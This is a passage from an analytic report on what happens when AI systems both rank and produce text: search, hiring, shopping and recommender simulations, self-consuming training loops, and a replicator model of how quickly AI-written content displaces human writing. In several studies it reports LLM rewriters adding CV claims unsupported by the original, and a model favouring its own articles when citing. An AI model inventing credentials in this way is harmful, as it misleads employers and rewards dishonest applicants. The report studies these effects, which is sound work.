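| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 0.626 → 0.628 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

Resembling the winners was only weakly linked to quality at first, and on average that link then weakened by more than half. This would be expected if length or layout had at first accompanied careful work, and producers of weaker documents had then copied the length and layout without taking the same care.

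The decline was uneven. In news, the link was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and then dropped to 0.060 by round 20, so news would have been an exception if the simulation had stopped five rounds earlier. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size in any one domain.

In the first of two controls, Gao and colleagues froze the documents and let the ranker continue. The similarity of the texts stayed at 0.732 in retail and 0.633 in debate, but it had to, because frozen texts can't become more or less alike. This control therefore can't show why the link to quality weakened.

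In the second, more useful control, the same model rewrote the documents toward features chosen at random. The link to quality changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when producers copied the winners. Retail offers the cleanest comparison because the link started at about 0.10 in both versions. In debate, the random features had almost no link to quality at the start (0.009), so there was little to weaken. In news, random rewriting produced about a third of the decline, which suggests that some of it comes from rewriting itself. The control supports the view that copying winners causes most of the decline, though it covers only three of the six domains.

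### Whether AI selection makes everything alike

Producers can adapt to the same AI selector without their texts becoming much more alike. In CHASE, the similarity of competing texts rose by only 0.005 on average, and in retail it fell. A lack of rewriting doesn't explain this result. Each losing document had a 2 in 7 chance of being rewritten in each round, so a document that lost all 20 rounds had a (5/7)^20 chance, or about 1 in 800, of never being rewritten.

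The similarity measure may have missed part of the change, though. It compares numerical representations that mostly reflect what a text is about, but many of the features that producers copied concerned form, such as word count, number of paragraphs and amount of bold type. Pages about two different kettles could adopt identical headings and bullet points without scoring as more alike. Convergence in form was probably incomplete too. If every page had ended up with the same layout, the 25 measured features could hardly have distinguished winners from losers, but in all six domains they did so better at the end than at the start.

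The CV study found clear convergence, and two differences from CHASE probably explain most of the contrast. One is how freely the models could invent. CHASE instructed its rewriter to preserve the facts, and an audit of 3,472 rewrites found fabrication in 3.4% of them. The CV study found no support for at least 37% of sentences. One figure is a share of documents and the other a share of sentences, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The CVs had grown alike mainly by making the same claims, since removing the unsupported material also removed nearly all of the added similarity.

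The other difference is the target. A similarity score rewards closeness to a single text, the job posting, and texts that are all close to one point must be close to each other. If two CVs each have a cosine similarity of *s* with the posting, their similarity to one another is at least

2*s*² − 1.

At *s* = 0.7, they can have almost nothing in common, since their minimum similarity is −0.02. At *s* = 0.9, their similarity must be at least 0.62. An LLM that ranks kettles does not set such a target. It can favour long, well-organised descriptions without requiring every kettle to have the same features.

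AI selection therefore doesn't have to homogenise content. It is most likely to do so when the selector rewards resemblance to one text and producers can write whatever achieves it. Job applications nearly meet both conditions, because each employer publishes the text to match and can't easily check every claim. Sellers have less freedom, since a buyer who receives a kettle without the advertised thermostat will send it back. However, both studies are simulations, and 20 rounds with one ranker can't rule out slow convergence.

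### When the audience changes too

The simulations keep the selector's preferences fixed while producers adapt, but on a video platform, recommendations also change what viewers like. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) prove in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* that this two-way influence can eliminate nearly all diversity, even when the recommender has no preference for AI-made content.

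Their model represents each user's taste and each creator's style as an arrow of length 1. A user likes a creator's work if the angle between their arrows is less than 90 degrees. At every step, the system recommends one creator to each user. The user's arrow then turns toward the creator's if the user liked the work, and away from it otherwise. Creators likewise turn toward users who liked their work and away from those who didn't.

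A user and a creator who start 60 degrees apart move closer with each encounter, while a pair who start 120 degrees apart move further apart until they point in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues prove that, from almost any starting point, all users and creators eventually gather in one tight cluster or two opposite ones, however many dimensions of taste there are.

The proof treats the system as a random process that can get into such a state but can't get out. From almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to it. If every creator has at least a chance *p*₀ of reaching every user, then with *m* users a sequence of *T* steps has a probability of at least *p*₀^(*mT*). The chance that it still hasn't happened after *K* attempts is at most

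(1 − *p*₀^(*mT*))^*K*,

which shrinks to zero as *K* grows. "Eventually" may be a very long time. With ten users, a *p*₀ of 1% and a sequence of ten steps, the guaranteed probability per attempt is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The theorem gives no speed, and Lin and colleagues leave that question open. Their simulated systems did polarise, so the real process is presumably much faster than this bound.

The theorem also assumes that users' tastes change. Every encounter must affect a user by at least some minimum amount, and creators must adapt at most half as fast as users. An LLM selector with fixed tastes is like a user who never changes, so the speed condition would hold only for creators who never change either. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to CHASE or conflict with its result. Lin and colleagues adopted their speed limits to simplify the proof, and they report that polarisation still occurred in simulations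 that broke them. The theorem is more relevant where developers retrain a selector on users' choices, or where people come to like what AI systems show them.

The assumption that every creator can reach every user matters even more. Many platforms first narrow the choice to the *k* creators who best match each user. With *n* creators, the market can then remain stable with *n*/*k* clusters, rounded down, so 100 creators and a shortlist of five could sustain 20 clusters. Showing users random content to add variety can bring back the conditions for collapse, while a narrow focus on relevance can prevent it. AI shopping agents and search engines also pass on only a few items, so they are closer to the narrow case. The result shows that a varied market can last once it exists, but not that a market will become varied.

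### AI writing as an entry charge

Even when texts stay varied, adaptation can leave producers worse off. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of AI writing help a "gate tax", and it works much like the rise in the cutoff from 70 to 80. Once chatbot use is widespread, using one only secures the place a producer would have had anyway, and those who can't or won't use one are shut out. In an early version of their study, Laurito and colleagues suggest that such losses could compound, as they do in other kinds of discrimination. For example, an accountant who misses one shortlist gets less experience to put on her next CV.

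How much the charge matters depends on how much people lose by not paying it. In the simulated shop, they would usually lose little. If a competitor's rewrite gains it five points of market share, the other seven sellers lose about 0.7 points each on average. Losses would be larger if several competitors made gains like those in mousepads or iPhone covers. In hiring, the same small disadvantage does more harm, because losing one place can mean getting no interview.

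Polished writing was never free, and AI has probably made it cheaper for people who write badly or in a second language, since a chatbot costs less than a professional CV writer. For them the change is welcome. Laurito and colleagues are concerned instead about people whose own writing used to be good enough and who now have to pay for a style that the selector happens to reward.

Even with free chatbots, applicants may still have to pay to compete, because selectors rank them against each other. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, models that were then cheap or free barely raised scores, while expensive ones raised them a lot. Today's free models are far better than those, but an applicant who uses one is still at a disadvantage if others have something better.

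Adapting to AI selectors can require dishonesty as well as money. In the CV study, nearly all of the improvement in match came from claims the original CV didn't support. An applicant who uses a chatbot and then deletes everything untrue may keep little of the benefit, while one who leaves it in risks rejection if the employer finds out. Where employers don't check, the system favours people willing to overstate their experience.

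Cohen and colleagues propose a "two-ticket" scheme, in which the employer runs its own LLM on each CV it receives and considers the result alongside the version the applicant sent. The accountant who scored 75 on her own would then score 85 and clear the new cutoff of 80. They prove that the scheme reduces the disparity between applicants with better and worse LLMs and makes hiring more accurate, if the employer aims to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. The disparity disappears as the employer considers more and more rewrites. The proof assumes that an LLM changes only a CV's style, not its facts. If the employer's model behaved like those in Pappalardo's study, it would add experience that applicants had never claimed.

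## What happens when AI output re-enters the pool

In the simulations of adaptation, producers rewrote existing items, so the number of items stayed the same. AI also adds new items to the pool. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how often to descale a kettle. The system searches its index and passes the five best pages to an LLM, which writes an answer. A website owner publishes that answer as a page, and the search engine indexes it. The next time someone asks, the new page competes with the five pages it came from. It has an advantage because all of it answers this one question, while a kettle's manual may cover descaling in a single paragraph. If the new page reaches the top five, it replaces an older one and influences the next answer, which may also be published as a page.

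### Ten cycles of searching and writing

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated ten such cycles with 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets. The collection started with only human-written documents. In the first cycle, five LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, each wrote from memory a text of about 100 words on every question, and the researchers added these texts to the index. In later cycles, each LLM read the top five search results before writing a new text. The researchers deleted telltale phrases such as "As an AI language model" and added the new texts too. After ten cycles, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in every dataset. The LLMs still answered about as many questions correctly as before.

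The design explains much of that fall. Each cycle added five AI texts per question and no human text, so by the tenth cycle there were 50 AI texts for 50 places, and nearly all of them got one. The AI texts also addressed these exact questions, which most of the human documents did not, so a search engine that ranked texts only by relevance might have produced a similar result.

The type of search engine mattered at first. After the first cycle, AI texts took 81% to 86% of the top five places with BGE, a dense retriever, but only 20% to 58% with BM25, an older method that matches keywords. Part of that gap may be source bias, which Xion and Nejdl note other researchers have also found for AI-made images and videos. But BGE was also better at finding answers, and a better retriever should rank a direct answer higher whoever wrote it. Before any AI text was added, BGE's top five results included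 a correct answer for 77% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 49% for BM25.

The accuracy of the answers stayed steady, but the search results changed. At first, the top five results usually mixed documents that contained the correct answer with documents that didn't. By the tenth cycle, almost all of them contained it when the LLM answered correctly, and almost none did when the LLM was wrong. Few answers switched between right and wrong in the later cycles, so the loop preserved the LLMs' mistakes without adding many new ones. But it made those mistakes harder to discover, because a reader who doubted a wrong answer was less likely to find a correct document among the top results.

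Better generators improved the answers, but human-written text still became less visible in the search results. In a separate run with BM25, Chen and colleagues introduced stronger models over successive cycles, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-3.5. The share of correct answers rose from 29.5% to 33.7% on one dataset and from 35.5% to 44.2% on another. Meanwhile, the human-written share of the top five results fell from 78% to 6% on the first dataset and from 87% to 19% on the second.

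### Twenty AI documents against ten human ones

A later experiment used stronger human competition and tracked pool share and exposure share separately. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) used Google to collect ten web documents for each of 1,000 search queries. They then told GPT-5-nano to act as a search engine optimisation (SEO) specialist and write 20 more documents per query, each based on a random combination of the human ones. They added one AI document per query in each of 20 rounds and kept the ten human documents the same.

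In each round, a ranker chose ten documents from the pool. The AI ranker was also GPT-5-nano, and BM25 provided a comparison. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of AI authorship among the chosen documents divided by the odds in the pool:

odds ratio = [*E*/(1 − *E*)] / [*P*/(1 − *P*)],

where *E* is the exposure share and *P* the pool share.

| AI documents per query | Pool share | Exposure share, AI ranker | Odds ratio, AI ranker | Exposure share, BM25 | Odds ratio, BM25 |
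|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 45% | 1.6 | 43% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 3.2 | 68% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 67% | 80% | 2.0 | 81% | 2.1 |

The odds ratio also shows how many times more likely an AI document was to be chosen than a human one. In the last row, the AI ranker chose eight of the 20 AI documents (40%) and two of the ten human ones (20%).

In the first row, five AI documents can fill at most half of the ten places, so the exposure share can't exceed 50% and the odds ratio can't exceed 2. The AI ranker chose 4.5 of the five on average, close to the maximum, so its odds ratio of 1.6 understates its preference.

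A rough correction is possible. Suppose the ranker fills its ten places one at a time, and each remaining AI document is always *w* times as likely to be taken next as each remaining human one. The fractions left over at the end then approximately satisfy

fraction of AI documents left = (fraction of human documents left)^*w*.

With 5 AI documents, about 10% of them and 45% of the human documents were left over, so *w* is about 2.9. The same calculation gives 5.2 with 10 AI documents and 2.3 with 20. For BM25, the three values are 2.3, 3.0 and 2.5.

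The AI ranker's preference still appears to peak in the middle row, probably because some human documents were much harder to beat than others. Doubling the number of AI documents from ten to 20 reduced the human documents' places only from 2.4 to 2.0, so the additional AI documents mostly competed with one another. Projecting the odds ratio of 3.2 forward would have given a final exposure share of 86%, six points above the actual figure.

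As in the earlier simulation, the answers didn't get worse. An LLM that answered the queries from the chosen documents was right 68% of the time before any AI documents entered the pool. After 20 rounds, it was right 70% of the time with the AI ranker and 68% with BM25. By then, 82% of the documents it cited were AI-written with the AI ranker, and 87% with BM25.

### How much of this is bias

The AI documents may have received more exposure from AI rankers partly because they were better, not just because AI wrote them. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the human documents. A ranker that chose at random among the correct documents would be 1.3 times as likely to choose an AI document as a human one. The observed exposure ratios were higher than that, but the AI documents may also have been more complete, because they combined material from several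 sources.

The AI documents also included distinctive keywords that the researchers had extracted from the human documents. BM25 scores a document by how often the query's words appear in it, with extra weight for rare words. It doesn't measure prose style, yet it favoured the AI documents almost as much as the AI ranker did. Most of their advantage therefore probably came from their content and keywords.

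The two rankers differed most clearly when the pool was evenly split between human and AI documents. AI documents then received 76% of exposure under the AI ranker and 68% under BM25. The eight-point gap could reflect a general preference for AI prose, a preference for the ranker's own output (GPT-5-nano both wrote and ranked the documents), or better judgment about which documents were useful. Yu and colleagues say that the AI ranker's exposure share was consistently above BM25's, but by the final round it was a point lower. The experiment had no human baseline and no ranker from another company, either of which would have helped to separate these explanations.

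A second condition shows that AI authorship alone wasn't enough for the AI ranker to favor a document. The generator wrote clickbait without using the human documents, and a second step replaced facts with plausible errors. GPT-5-mini judged 38% of the resulting documents correct. Even when these documents made up two thirds of the pool, the AI ranker gave them less than 0.1% of the places, while BM25 gave them between 14% and 24%, depending on the round. Errors can't fully explain the AI ranker's choices, because it excluded almost all the correct documents too. The cause may have been the clickbait style or a lack of useful detail.

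Other selectors provide less protection. In one version of their simulation, Chen and colleagues replaced the first batch of AI texts with texts that argued for a specific false answer. Three dense retrievers gave AI texts 49% to 74% of the top five places, and BM25 gave them 18% to 47%. On two of the four datasets, the planted answer became more common than the correct one. These false texts were direct answers without clickbait, so they may have been harder to spot. The dense retrievers also compared only numerical representations, while the AI ranker could weigh each document's content. Yu and colleagues point out that LLM rankers are often too expensive to use for every search in a large system.

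### Answers built from the model's own articles

*RAG Collapse* tests a narrower loop. In each round, Druck and Smith had a model answer a question ten times from a set of references. They then had it expand one or more of those answers into articles, which became references for later rounds.

The researchers used two kinds of question. Entity questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. They counted the answers to an entity question as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same things. Editorial questions ask for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They counted those answers as collapsed if the two answers in every pair they checked paraphrased each other. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 entity questions and 57 editorial ones.

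| Design | What happens each round | Entity questions collapsed, start → end | Editorial questions collapsed, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every reference | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | A new article replaces one original reference | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | A new article joins the pool, and a search picks what the model reads | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

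Answers collapsed in 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6%) across all the experiments, which also covered Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Answers didn't collapse in a control without self-authored articles.

Chance partly determined which answers survived. When the model listed the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at first and in none at the end. In nine runs of a question about the best Twitch streamers, different names survived each time. This resembles drift in Riis's model, where rare forms are the most likely to disappear. Names that few answers mentioned at first usually dropped out, while names in all ten answers dropped out only 7% to 10% of the time.

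Replacing one of the original references with a self-authored article was enough to start the process. After that replacement, the answers to 23% of entity questions had collapsed, compared with 29% in the same round when self-authored articles replaced all the references. One article may have had so much influence because the model cited self-authored articles more often. It cited 38.9% of those available to it, compared with 9.4% of the original references that a detector classified as AI-written and 7.4% of those classified as human-written.

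These rates suggest that the model had little general preference for AI text but strongly favoured its own. Quality doesn't seem to explain the gap. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score each reference and compared only those with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness. The model still cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the others. In a regression that controlled for eight quality scores, self-authorship raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points, while AI authorship by itself made no significant difference.

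However, an article the model wrote also repeats the model's own answer to the same question. As with the model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, a preference for an answer can look like a preference for its author. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the content or the style attracted the model. They suggest testing articles that state a different answer or were written by another model. Until someone does, the 26 points can't be compared with the own-model premium of about 2 points in the product, abstract and film tests, where the texts didn't contain an answer the selector had already given.

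These results also don't measure how much exposure human writers would lose. In the two replacement designs, the researchers themselves removed the original references. Only the search design let old and new articles compete, and it picked the model's own articles more often than their share of the pool would predict. But many of the original articles there were already AI-written, so the model's own articles were competing against a mix of human and AI writing.

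Different models can also converge. *RAG Collapse* describes *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025) as a simulation in which several LLMs communicate through a shared retrieval database and become more alike over time. *LLM Web Dynamics* treats this convergence as neither good nor bad in itself. Readers want agreement when a question has one well-supported answer, but on a question about the best video games, agreement may only mean that the alternatives have disappeared.

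### Recommenders that learn from clicks

In the loops described so far, the models stay fixed while the pool changes. Zhou and colleagues studied recommenders that also learn from what users click. They divided the spread of AI content into three phases and tested four recommenders on health, beauty and sports products from Amazon. Each product had a human-written description and an AI rewrite of it.

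In the first phase, AI text appears only among the items that the system can recommend. Recommenders already favoured the AI rewrites in 11 of the 12 combinations of recommender and product category. On the scale used earlier for retrievers, where negative numbers indicate a preference for AI text, the results ranged from −41 to +5.

In the second phase, AI text also enters users' histories. The researchers replaced a growing share of each user's past items with AI rewrites, without retraining the recommenders. All four recommenders then favoured AI text more strongly. They predict a user's next item from the previous ones, so a history full of AI text probably makes another AI-written description look like a better match.

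In the third phase, the recommenders retrain on simulated clicks. If a recommender slightly prefers AI descriptions, it places them higher, where users are more likely to click on them. The next version learns from those clicks and places AI descriptions higher still.

The strength of this effect depends on how users behave. In the simulation, the chance that a user looks at the item in position *k* is

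(1/*k*)^*η*,

where a larger *η* means that users pay less attention to lower positions. The table shows the four recommenders' preferences after ten rounds, averaged over the three product categories.

| *η* | Chance of looking at the second item | Preference after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −3 to −33 |
| 10 | 0.1% | −67 to −127 |
| Infinite | 0% | −107 to −128 |

The main results use an infinite *η*, so the simulated users never look past the first item. With *η* = 1, the preferences after ten rounds were similar to those in the first phase, which averaged between −9 and −36 for the four recommenders. The comparison is rough because the recommenders in the loop trained on only half of the data at a time, but it suggests that ten rounds of retraining need not amplify the bias much if users look further down the list. Real users favour the top of a list, but few ignore everything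 below the first item.

The simulated users also had no preference between human and AI descriptions of the same product. If real users disliked AI descriptions and skipped them, their clicks would train the recommender away from those descriptions. If users liked AI descriptions, the recommender's growing preference for them would partly reflect its users' tastes.

### Models that train on their own output

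Retraining can also change the generator. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied models that train on their own output while their users change. For example, a model that serves one group badly may lose users from that group and so collect fewer of their prompts for its next round of training.

In the main test, a model continued news articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and the next version trained on those continuations. The researchers reduced the left-leaning share of the articles from 40% to 22% over three generations, on a schedule fixed in advance, so the shift didn't depend on how well the model served either group. After each generation, the model continued a balanced set of 1,000 articles, and a classifier measured the share of continuations that leaned right. An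 unbiased model would score about 50%.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Right-leaning at the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Each version builds on the last, using its output | 56% | 71% |
| Each version builds on the last, using human articles | 56% | 60% |
| Each version starts from the base model, using the last version's output | 56% | 65% |
| Each version starts from the base model, using human articles | 56% | 61% |

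The mix of articles shifted in all four cases, but the lean grew more when the model trained on AI output. Training on AI output therefore had its own effect, which was larger when each version built on the last.

The evidence that the shift in users matters is weaker. Wang and colleagues conclude that it speeds up the growth in bias when each version builds on the last. With Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share reached 74.0% with the shift, compared with 70.6% in an ordinary loop. But the ordinary loop also reused the same prompts in every generation. When the researchers used new prompts and kept the left-leaning share at 40%, the right-leaning share reached 74.6%. The new prompts may therefore explain the difference between the first two results.

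Keeping data from earlier generations slowed the growth of the political lean but didn't stop it. It worked almost as well as using human data in a test of whether models came to prefer factual over creative writing. In a third test, the gap between a model's accuracy on easy and hard maths problems narrowed, but this was hardly an improvement because overall accuracy also fell.

These loops had no selector, since each model trained on whatever the last one wrote. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues added one. They used an automatic coherence score to pick a better and a worse continuation for each prompt, then trained the model to prefer the better one. The right-leaning share stayed near its initial 63%, ending at 61% or 62% depending on the training method, and the text became more coherent. A selector that rewards something other than the existing bias can therefore keep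 that bias from growing, at least over three generations.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* analyses selection by users whose tastes shift toward the model's output. If the model trains only on the outputs they choose, any item with a large enough head start in both the model's output and the users' tastes eventually takes over completely. Which item takes over depends on the starting point, so it needn't be the one users would have liked best without the model's influence.

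Regularly adding outside data can prevent this. In the opening section's toy case, a generator retrained on selected drafts went from half ornate to almost entirely ornate within three rounds. Suppose instead that half of every training set is human text, of which half is ornate. If *x* is the current ornate share, the next one is

0.25 + 0.5 × [1 − (1 − *x*)²],

which settles at about 71%. If human text makes up only a fifth of the training set, the ornate share settles at 89%. The human text keeps the plain style alive, but the selector still leaves it rarer than it is in human writing. The paper proves that, with enough outside data, the model and its users' tastes converge to the same state from any starting point.

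Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that share training data, including each other's output. They prove that the pair reaches a stable state if both use enough real data. But training one model on more of the outputs its users prefer can eventually make it serve them worse. This happens because the change affects the second model, whose output then returns to the first as training data. Earlier work had found that such selection always helps a single isolated model.

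### What the simulations leave out

In the search simulations, the set of human-made documents never grows, and no writer responds to losing readers. In reality, some might stop writing. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a platform with three creators: one with broad appeal, one who serves a niche audience well and one whose work nobody wants. The first gets 200 of every 210 recommendations, the second gets ten and the third gets none. If creators tend to leave when they get too little exposure, the platform is likely to lose the niche creator as well as the bad one. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum of exposure would keep the niche creator but would also force the platform to recommend bad work. If human writers left, human exposure could fall faster than in the simulations. New writers, or existing ones who learned what selectors reward, could slow the fall.

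Operators can also filter the top search results. Chen and colleagues tested two filters, and both slowed the loss of human text without stopping it. The first used an AI-text detector to remove machine-written documents. On one dataset, it kept the human share of the top five results above 30% after ten cycles, whereas human text quickly disappeared from those results without a filter. But answer accuracy fell on all four datasets, by more than 14% on one, perhaps because the detector also removed useful human documents. The second filter replaced documents that repeated too much of the others' wording. It maintained or improved accuracy but preserved little human text.

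Detection may be even less effective against the loop in *RAG Collapse*, where one missed article can start a collapse. Detection would also miss articles by people who take their facts or recommendations from a chatbot but write the text themselves. Druck and Smith didn't test any countermeasures, and they note that commercial systems may already use some.

The simulations' rates of publication are arbitrary too. Yu and colleagues added 20 AI documents per query and no human ones. If one human document as good as the original ten had joined the pool with each AI document, the pool would have held 30 human documents and 20 AI ones after 20 rounds. If an AI document were still twice as likely as a human one to get a place, the AI exposure share would be (20 × 2)/(20 × 2 + 30), or 57%, instead of 80%.

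## How fast a preference changes the mix

In the search simulations, the researchers chose how many AI documents to add each round. In a market, that number depends partly on what has already succeeded, because sellers imitate listings that sold and publishers write more of what attracted readers. This report uses its own small model to illustrate how quickly such copying would turn a selector's preference into a change in the pool. The model is not a forecast.

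Its mathematics comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how the mix of types in a population changes when some leave more copies than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the standard rule, known as the replicator dynamics. If a type has share *p* and fitness *W*, and the average fitness is *W̄*, its next share is

*p*′ = *pW*/*W̄*.

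Here, an item's fitness is the number of new items that producers model on it. Suppose that each round they replace the whole pool with copies of what selectors chose. If AI-made items have pool share *x* and selection advantage *w*, their fitness is *w* times that of human-made items. Dividing the rule for AI-made items by the rule for human-made ones cancels the average and leaves

*x*′/(1 − *x*′) = *w* × *x*/(1 − *x*).

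Each round therefore multiplies the odds by *w*. Raising the pool share from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 50% (even odds) multiplies the odds by 19, which takes ln 19/ln *w* rounds.

| Rate at which selectors choose the AI text | *w* | Rounds from 5% to 50% | Rounds from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% (GPT-4's product descriptions, average AI selector) | 8.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 77% (the same descriptions, least favourable AI selector) | 3.35 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
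| 55% (dense retrievers trained on relevance labels) | 1.2 | 16 | 32 |
| 52% | 1.1 | 31 | 62 |

The rest of this section uses the 77% rate, the bottom of Żatuchin's range. Even that may be too high for current shopping agents. In the simulated shop of Allouah and colleagues, the average gains from an AI rewrite, for a product that starts with an eighth of sales, correspond to a *w* of about 1.3 to 1.5, or 7 to 13 rounds.

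A round is the time it takes for selectors to choose and producers to respond. That might be a day for web articles, a hiring season for CVs or a year for conference papers, so 2.4 rounds could take anywhere from a few days to more than two years. An experiment on preferences measures *w* but not the length of a round, so its results alone can't be used to predict the date by which the mix will change.

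Old items also tend to stay in the pool. If producers replace only a tenth of the pool each round, AI text takes about 20 rounds to grow from 5% to 50% with a *w* of 3.35, eight times as long as with full replacement.

### When people make some of the choices

The research assistants hired by Laurito and colleagues chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, a selection advantage of 0.36/0.64, or 0.56. Call this *h*. If people made every choice, AI descriptions would lose ground each round. Suppose instead that AI selectors make a fraction *m* of the choices and people make the rest, all from the same large pool. The next pool share is then

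*x*′ = *m* × *wx*/(1 − *x* + *wx*) + (1 − *m*) × *hx*/(1 − *x* + *hx*).

To find out whether AI text can enter a human market, assume that it is very rare. Both denominators are then close to 1, and each round multiplies its share by *mw* + (1 − *m*)*h*. It spreads if that factor exceeds 1, which requires

*m* > (1 − *h*)/(*w* − *h*) = 0.44/2.79 ≈ 0.16.

The same method shows when human text disappears. Its advantage is 1/*w* with AI selectors and 1/*h* with people, so when human text is very rare, each round multiplies its share by *m*/*w* + (1 − *m*)/*h*. It dwindles toward zero if that factor is below 1, which requires

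*m* > (1/*h* − 1)/(1/*h* − 1/*w*) = 0.78/1.48 ≈ 0.53.

Between the two thresholds, both kinds of text persist. If AI selectors make 30% of the choices, AI text grows by about 40% a round when it is rare, and human text by about 33% when it is rare. People who prefer human descriptions still make 70% of the choices when few such descriptions remain, so each remaining one is chosen more often. Population geneticists use a similar model, developed by Levene, for two habitats that favour different genes. *Sympatric ecological divergence with coevolution of niche preference* describes each habitat as contributing to a common pool in proportion to its size, regardless of which type did well there.

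Between the thresholds, the AI share settles at

*x*\* = *m*/(1 − *h*) − (1 − *m*)/(*w* − 1).

This gives an AI share of the pool of 25% when AI selectors make 25% of the choices and 66% when they make 40%. Each percentage point of choices that shifts from people to AI adds about 2.7 points to that share.

The thresholds are no more reliable than the human baseline, which comes from six judges. If people chose the AI description 44% of the time instead of 36%, the thresholds would be 0.08 and 0.28. At 28%, they would be 0.21 and 0.69. The upper threshold is less sensitive to how strongly AI selectors prefer AI text. If they chose it 89% of the time instead of 77%, the threshold would fall only from 0.53 to 0.47, and even if they always chose it, the threshold would not fall below 1 − *h*, or 0.44. In this model, human descriptions therefore survive as long as people make more than about 56%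 of the choices.

Human judges preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human-written ones, so AI text would spread in both categories even without AI selectors. The AI-written share of abstracts would rise from 5% to 50% in 6.6 rounds with human selectors and in 2.3 rounds with AI selectors.

The thresholds also assume that AI selectors and people choose separately, but a recruiter often chooses from a shortlist made by software. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models a similar sequence, in which a model's owner selects outputs and the public then responds. In such a sequence, the advantages multiply. With the product figures, the combined advantage is 3.35 × 0.56, or about 1.9, and AI text goes from 5% to 50% in fewer than five rounds even though people make every final decision. To stop this growth, people would have to choose the AI text less than 23% of the time.

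### When AI items are cheaper to make

A publisher who sees an AI article succeed can produce ten more in the time it takes to write one by hand, so a selected AI item may lead to more new items than a selected human one. If it leads to *k* times as many, each round multiplies the odds by *kw*, instead of the *w* that applies when both lead to equally many.

Suppose people make all the choices and prefer human descriptions, giving the AI ones a selection advantage of 0.56. AI text still spreads if 0.56*k* exceeds 1, so when *k* is above about 1.78, it displaces human text from the pool almost entirely.

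Cheap production and AI selectors also reinforce each other. A cost advantage of *k* = 1.5 is too small to overcome people's preferences when people make all the choices. With that advantage, however, AI text can enter once AI selectors make 4% of the choices, and human text disappears once they make 19%. Without it, the thresholds were 16% and 53%.

### Why a rising AI share doesn't reveal its cause

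Because *k* and *w* multiply, different combinations of the two can produce the same growth. In each of the three markets below, the AI share of the pool rises from 5% to 15%, 37%, 66% and then 87% over four rounds. The last column shows what selectors choose when that share reaches 37%.

| Market | *w* | *k* | AI exposure share at a pool share of 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI selectors prefer AI text, and costs are equal | 3.35 | 1 | 66% |
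| Selectors have no preference, and AI text is cheap | 1 | 3.35 | 37% |
| People prefer human text, and AI text is very cheap | 0.56 | 5.95 | 25% |

Counting only AI items would show no difference between these markets, but removing the AI selectors' preference would stop the growth in the first market and have no effect in the second.

Telling them apart requires comparing the pool with what selectors chose from it. The odds ratio used earlier to compare exposure share with pool share gives *w*. The odds in the next pool, divided by the odds among the chosen items, give *k*. Since the growth factor is *kw*, its logarithm is ln *k* + ln *w*, and the two terms roughly show how much each factor contributes. With the retrievers' advantage of 1.2 and a *k* of 3, preference accounts for about 14% of the growth on this logarithmic scale. Without it, the rise from 5% to 50% would take 2.7 rounds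 instead of 2.3.

The distinction matters in practice, as sales of self-published novels on Amazon show. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 14,419 such novels. Books with more than a quarter of their text detected as AI made up 20.0% of titles but 12.1% of early sales, while books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of early sales. Dividing the ratio of the two groups' sales by the ratio of their titles gives a *w* of about 0.53 for the AI books. Their share of sales nevertheless rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in mid-2026.

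In the model, growth with a *w* of 0.53 requires a *k* of at least 1.9. That *k* would cover every reason for extra supply, including authors who took up AI without having seen an AI book succeed. The 0.53 isn't a pure measure of readers' taste for AI prose, since none of the books disclosed AI use and sales also depend on covers, marketing and Amazon's own rankings. Still, the rise isn't evidence that selectors favour AI text, because the AI books sold worse per title than the others.

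### How many items a selector compares

The recursion assumes that every choice is made from a very large set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* works out what happens when a selector sees only *K* items at a time, drawn at random from the pool. If a type with advantage *w* is rare, one round multiplies its share by

*Kw*/(*w* + *K* − 1).

This factor can't exceed *K*, however strong the preference. With pairs and a *w* of 3.35, a rare AI text wins 77% of its contests instead of the 50% expected by chance, so the factor is 1.54. At that *w*, AI text takes more than six rounds to grow from 5% to 50% of the mix.

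Small choice sets also change the thresholds for the product descriptions:

| Items compared at a time | AI text enters above | Human text disappears above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *m* = 0.34 | *m* = 0.34 |
| 10 | *m* = 0.19 | *m* = 0.49 |
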